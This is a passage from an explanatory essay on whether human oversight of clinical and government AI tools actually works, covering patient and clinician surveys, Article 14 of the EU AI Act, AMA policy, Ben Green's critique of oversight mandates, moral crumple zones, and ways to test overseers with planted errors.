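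A person can sensibly consult a source she only half trusts if she checks what it tells her. But Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) reports that 62% use AI to understand symptoms before deciding whether to seek care; if the AI wrongly reassures someone who then stays at home, no doctor will have a chance to override it.

People may also distrust AI in general and still find its advice convincing. DHInsights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) describes a study in which 300 people read medical advice without knowing who or what had written it. They rated the AI's answers as more trustworthy than the doctors', even when the AI was wrong. Unlike a poll about "AI in healthcare", the study measured reactions to the text rather than to the AI label.

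Patients' comfort with a supervised AI is not evidence that the supervision works. U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy & Innovation's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* describes research suggesting that public acceptance depends on visible safeguards and demonstrated effectiveness. Patients can see that a doctor is present, but not whether the doctor would notice a wrong suggestion. In the simulated cases, many doctors followed planted errors.

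### What clinicians ask for

Doctors want evidence that the tools work. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which questioned 1,692 physicians, more than 80% used AI at work, about double the share in 2023. Among the respondents, 88% said that validation of safety and effectiveness was important for adopting AI, and the same share were at least mildly concerned about losing skills.

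Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that 74% of clinicians expected deskilling to be among the greatest risks of relying too much on AI. The survey covered 355 clinicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*. Wolters Kluwer sells the medical reference UpToDate, so it has a commercial interest in clinicians' doubts about general chatbots. The survey shows only that clinicians consider deskilling likely, and direct evidence for it is still limited.

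Researchers learn little from surveys with fixed answers about what would help a clinician judge a recommendation. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know what to do with a result, which patients it was relevant to and how it fitted into their work. The clinicians also tried the systems themselves and developed a practical sense of how to use them.

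The clinicians left much of the trust and accountability to institutions. This is often sensible, because a hospital, unlike a single doctor, can test a tool on thousands of cases. But they also said they had little legal or organisational support when the AI's output was uncertain or wrong. If the hospital relies on its doctors to catch errors, while the doctors assume the hospital has already ruled them out, each may check less than the other expects. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but they can point to a risk that a poll of patients or an accuracy test would miss.

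### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include many AI medical devices and systems used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

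The person overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output";
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

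For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Practice in American healthcare seems far from that standard. Yesil reports that 89% of providers had used AI in the past year, but only 20% had formal training in it.

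The Act originally set a deadline of 2 August 2026 for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2027 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone these deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Under either timetable, Article 14 does not yet apply to AI medical devices.

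Article 14 is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias, but knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. The doctors in Qazi's trial had taken a course on evaluating AI output critically, yet faulty advice still lowered their scores. Article 14 also does not mention the opposite mistake, under-reliance, which did more damage in most of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. A hospital that trained its staff only to be suspicious of AI could make under-reliance worse.

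The Act does not define effective oversight either. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) proposes four conditions: the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to act on her judgment, and suitable intentions. A clinician who receives an alert after the patient has left with the medicine fails the first condition, and one who sees a risk score but not the facts behind it may fail the second.

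### The American Medical Association's policy

The American Medical Association, the largest association of US doctors, has used the term "augmented intelligence" in its policy since 2018 to stress that AI should support human intelligence, not replace it. Its 2023 principles call for a person to intervene at specified points in any clinical decision that AI influences. Under these principles, physicians should apply their own judgment earlier when the potential harm to the patient is greater.

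Under AMA policy, developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment should also accept liability for harm that arises directly from the system's failures. If an institution requires doctors to use a system and this prevents them from reducing the risk, the institution should be liable. The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in moving liability away from them, but it is reasonable to place liability on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. These policies guide the AMA's lobbying and advice but do not have the force of law.

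### How oversight can protect a bad system

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that oversight rules can do harm even when they are well meant. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found they generally assume people can judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes. Research suggests people often can't do this. The rules then offer little protection but make a flawed algorithm easier to defend, because officials can answer objections by pointing to the person who makes the final decision.

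Suppose a benefits agency buys software that flags possible fraud and wrongly accuses many claimants. When critics object, the agency replies that a caseworker reviews every flag. She has three minutes per case and sees only the data the software has already used. Her review stops few wrong accusations, but without it the agency might have had to abandon the software. If people accept AI decisions when a person can override them, as the polls suggest, sellers and agencies have good reason to offer an override, whether or not anyone can use it well.

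Green's evidence does not show that oversight always fails. In Allegheny County, staff who had access to the original files often set aside risk scores that were wrong. Green's argument concerns government algorithms and applies only partly to medicine, because regulators already examine many medical devices before sale. But they usually examine how the device performs, and a device can pass even if clinicians use its advice badly.

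In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. After an accident, the blame can fall on the nearest person, even if she had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Her description closely fits a crash in March 2018, when an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and failing to counter the complacency that develops when people monitor automation. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The crash was partly her fault and partly the result of relying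 on one person to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours.

A clinician could face blame whether she follows the AI or overrides it. If she dismisses a warning that proves correct, the log shows that she was warned, and if she follows advice that proves wrong, she is still the one who signed the prescription. She might then follow the AI just because that is easier to defend, which would remove the independent judgment that justified involving her in the decision.

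### Testing the overseers

Defenders of oversight can accept much of this and conclude that institutions should make oversight work. Training is an obvious start, but Qazi's results suggest that institutions also need to test whether the training has succeeded. Airports already do something similar. Their software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage, records whether the screener notices, and then identifies the image as a test.

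A hospital could mix past cases with known outcomes, some with wrong AI advice, into a clinician's ordinary work. Judging any one clinician would require many cases with wrong advice. If she catches 8 of 10 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be between 44% and 97% (a 95% confidence interval). If she catches 80 of 100, the range is 71% to 87%. Testing a whole department together would be quicker and would show whether having clinicians check the AI's advice works, though it could not identify the clinicians who need help.

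Override counts take less work to collect but are easy to misread, because doctors at two hospitals can override an AI equally often and differ greatly in how often they are right to do so. Hospitals therefore need to follow up a sample of overridden and accepted recommendations to find out which were correct.

Green would go further and put the burden of proof on government agencies. He argues that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should justify using one at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public should then be able to review that justification, and the agency should need democratic approval to proceed. This would prevent agencies from treating the presence of a human overseer as proof that an algorithm is safe.

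Requiring proof of near-perfect oversight could keep out tools that would help. Caseworkers and doctors make mistakes without AI, so an imperfect system with imperfect oversight may be better than what it replaces. A fair test would compare people working alone, the AI alone and the two together, and repeat the comparison after major updates. If the reviewers do not improve accuracy, the institution could give them more time and information, restrict the AI to cases in which it is reliable enough to act alone, or stop using it. It could also keep the reviewers for another purpose, such as hearing appeals, as long as it does not present them as a safeguard against the AI's errors.
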